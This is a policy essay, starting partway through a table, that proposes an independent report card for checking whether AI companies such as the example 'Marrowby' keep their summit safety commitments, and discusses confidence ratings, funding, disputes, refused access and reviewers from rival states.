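|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Public: the framework and an archived copy | Card staff | Met | High | Nothing withheld |
| 2. Publish usage findings before the Geneva summit (New Delhi) | Public: report of 2 June 2027 | Card staff | Met | High that it was published; nobody checked the figures | Nothing needed from the company's private records |
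| 3. Explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment (Seoul) | Public: company web page and statements from three testers | Card staff | Met | High | Nothing withheld |
| 4. Assess each model's risks before release (Seoul) | Confidential: test logs and approvals for all five models | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Met | High | Test questions could help someone build a weapon |
| 5. Protect unreleased model weights (Seoul) | Confidential: 299 random access records and a break-in test | Security auditor | Met | Medium | Details of the defences would help attackers |
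| 6. Be able to shut down the models it runs (Paris) | Confidential: a shutdown drill that the auditor watched | Security auditor | Met | Medium | The system's layout would help attackers |
| 7. Tell the public when it changes its framework (Seoul) | Confidential: internal memo of 11 January. Public: framework not updated until 20 March | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Not met | High | The memo describes an unreleased model; the dates are public |
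| 8. Hold back a model if its risks stay too high (Seoul) | None | None | Not examined | None | The review covered released models only |

Confidence is high when a record made at the time matches one that the company doesn't control. For the fourth commitment, the testers' own emails confirmed the dates in Marrowby's logs. The fifth gets only medium confidence because even 299 clean records can't rule out a rare breach. The auditor watched one shutdown drill, which may not represent every system that Marrowby runs. A verdict based mostly on what staff told the reviewer would get low confidence.

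The seventh row shows why private access matters even for checking a promise about transparency. Marrowby raised its danger threshold for cyberattacks in January and used the new threshold for more than two months before telling anyone. Someone reading the public framework in February would have had no reason to suspect the change.

### Why not give one grade?

The fairest short summary of this card is that Marrowby met six of the seven commitments that reviewers examined, and that nobody examined the eighth. A percentage score would depend on how the card treats the eighth. Counting it as a failure gives Marrowby 75%. Leaving it out gives 86%, which rewards Marrowby for a review that didn't cover its hardest commitment. Other companies would soon notice and try to narrow their own reviews.

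A grade would also make Marrowby look the same as a company whose reviewers examined all eight commitments and found two broken. Both would score 75%, but the other company has no commitments left to examine. Without a grade, someone worried about dangerous models can see that the most important question about Marrowby is still open and ask for the next review to cover it.

The longer summary also shows how much the confidential review added. Public documents alone would have shown that Marrowby met three of its eight commitments, but not whether it met the other five, so the total could have been anywhere from three to eight. The review narrows this to six or seven, if its verdicts are right.

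If each of the three favourable confidential verdicts has a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes in one don't affect the others, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. But two of the verdicts come from the same auditor, who could have made the same mistake in both. A separate column for confidence lets readers account for these risks themselves, which they couldn't do with only a B or a 75%.

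### Who should run the card, and who should pay?

The host government is the obvious candidate to produce the report card, but it wants a successful summit and may not welcome a list of broken promises in the opening week. The role of host also passes to another country after a year or two. The OECD already collects companies' reports and has staff who know them, but China isn't a member. An independent non-profit could start soonest, but would have more trouble getting access to confidential records.

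A small permanent office in Geneva, attached to an existing international organisation, seems the best long-term choice. It would keep the register, set the criteria and appoint the reviewers. Its board could adopt GNI's rule that every decision needs support from each group of members. But the reviewers should decide the factual verdicts, since they have seen the evidence.

Companies would probably have to provide most of the money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a review thorough enough to check release decisions costs $1 million or more, so reviewing all 20 Seoul signatories would cost at least $20 million. By comparison, the Swiss government expects the summit's main event to cost about CHF 6 million in total.

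Under GNI's arrangement, each company chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. A better system would have companies pay into a common fund according to their revenue and have the office assign the reviewers. A small Indian developer would then pay far less than Google, and reviewers wouldn't depend on pleasing a particular company to be hired again. The Federal Council has promised that sponsors' money won't influence the summit's agenda or its political results. The report card would need the same rule, along with a public list of who paid what.

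### Disputes and refusals

A company may dispute what happened or what its promise meant. Disputes about facts are easier to settle. Marrowby could have two weeks to reply to a draft verdict, for example by producing a public notice from January that the reviewer had missed. If Marrowby and the reviewer still disagreed, a second reviewer with the same access would decide. The office would publish the company's objection next to the verdict, whoever won.

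Disputes about what a promise means need a different procedure, because more evidence won't resolve them. The office should decide what each promise requires before the review starts, then apply that reading to every company. It could rule that a model counts as released once any member of the public can use it. Google would then have known in advance that Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as released even if the company called it "experimental". A company could appeal a ruling to the board, but not after learning that it had failed.

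If a company refuses access, the card should record this separately from "not examined". Nobody asked Marrowby for records of its unreleased models, so the empty eighth row doesn't count against it. Had the reviewer asked and Marrowby said no, readers would want to know why. An independent arbiter could look at the reason, and the card would then show one of two results:

- **Access refused, reason accepted.** The law or a contract prevents disclosure, or the risk is too great. The card names the obstacle and, where possible, the office looks for a reviewer who can get around it, such as one with a security clearance.
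- **Access refused without a good reason.** The card states that the company had the chance to show it kept its promise and declined. If it refuses again at the next review, the verdict becomes "not met".

The last step is harsh, since the company might have kept its promise. But without it, refusing access would always be safer for a company than letting a reviewer find a breach. GNI's rule that assessors must report any access they lacked is a good start, though its public reports don't include this detail for each company.

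### Companies from rival states

Zhipu, the Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, is unlikely to show its test logs to an American evaluator, and the Chinese government might not let it. OpenAI and the American government would presumably react the same way to a Chinese reviewer.

The EITI handles a similar problem by combining national reviews with a common standard. Each country appoints its own administrator, and an international board checks whether the country followed the rules. For a summit report card, a Chinese firm could review Zhipu and an American firm could review OpenAI, using the same questions and form. However, the Chinese and American governments would not fully trust each other's reviewers.

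A second reviewer, from a country that both sides accept, could help without seeing all the evidence. The list of released models is public, so this reviewer could choose which releases to check once the company could no longer change its records. The local reviewer would read the files and pass on only dates and version numbers. For a small enough model, a secure enclave could also run a foreign evaluator's test without either side seeing the other's data. The card would name each reviewer's country, and the confidence rating would be lower if only a local reviewer had seen the evidence.

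Political agreement may be harder to get than the technical arrangements. The first session of the UN's dialogue on AI, in Geneva in July 2026, included all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is a month before the summit and would be a natural place to ask governments for consent. Until they give it, the card could grade every signatory on public evidence and mark whatever that evidence can't settle "not examined". Chinese companies would then not look worse because no reviewer had visited them.

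### Could a card do harm?

A card could reassure people too much. If Marrowby advertised that independent reviewers had confirmed six of its commitments, many customers would conclude that its models were safe. The reviewers would have shown only that Marrowby kept most of its promises, and some of those were easy to keep. GNI's long run of favourable verdicts is a reason to worry about this. Printing the broken and unexamined commitments as prominently as the others would help, and the office could forbid companies to quote one result without the rest. Journalists would still shorten the card's findings. The risk seems acceptable mainly because companies already make such claims with no outside check.

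Fewer companies might sign, as may have happened with the firmer Paris Call. The precedents are mixed. GNI assessed three companies in its first round and eleven in each of its two most recent published rounds, so confidential review didn't stop it growing. The EITI also grew, but the United States stopped implementing it in 2017, and Azerbaijan left that year after the EITI's board suspended it over restrictions on civil society.

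A card on existing pledges would be less affected by this problem, because the companies have already signed. They could refuse confidential access, but they couldn't stop anyone from checking public documents or recording the refusal. For new pledges, losing a few signatories might be worthwhile if the remaining companies' promises meant more, but not if the companies with the most capable models left.

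The most serious danger is probably that companies will make weaker pledges. A company that expects a check has good reason to promise only what it already does, or to add another qualifier such as "as appropriate". The Asian group's proposal at the May workshop would make this harder by requiring every commitment to have an owner and a review process before the summit accepted it. The register could also require each company to state what evidence would show that it had broken its promise. A company that couldn't name any would have to sign under a separate heading for general aspirations, which the card wouldn't grade.

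Companies could respond with promises that are precise but trivial, such as publishing a web page every year. The register should therefore show each new promise beside the company's old ones. If Marrowby signed a weaker promise in Geneva, readers would see that its Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model still stood, and that nobody had yet checked whether Marrowby was keeping it.
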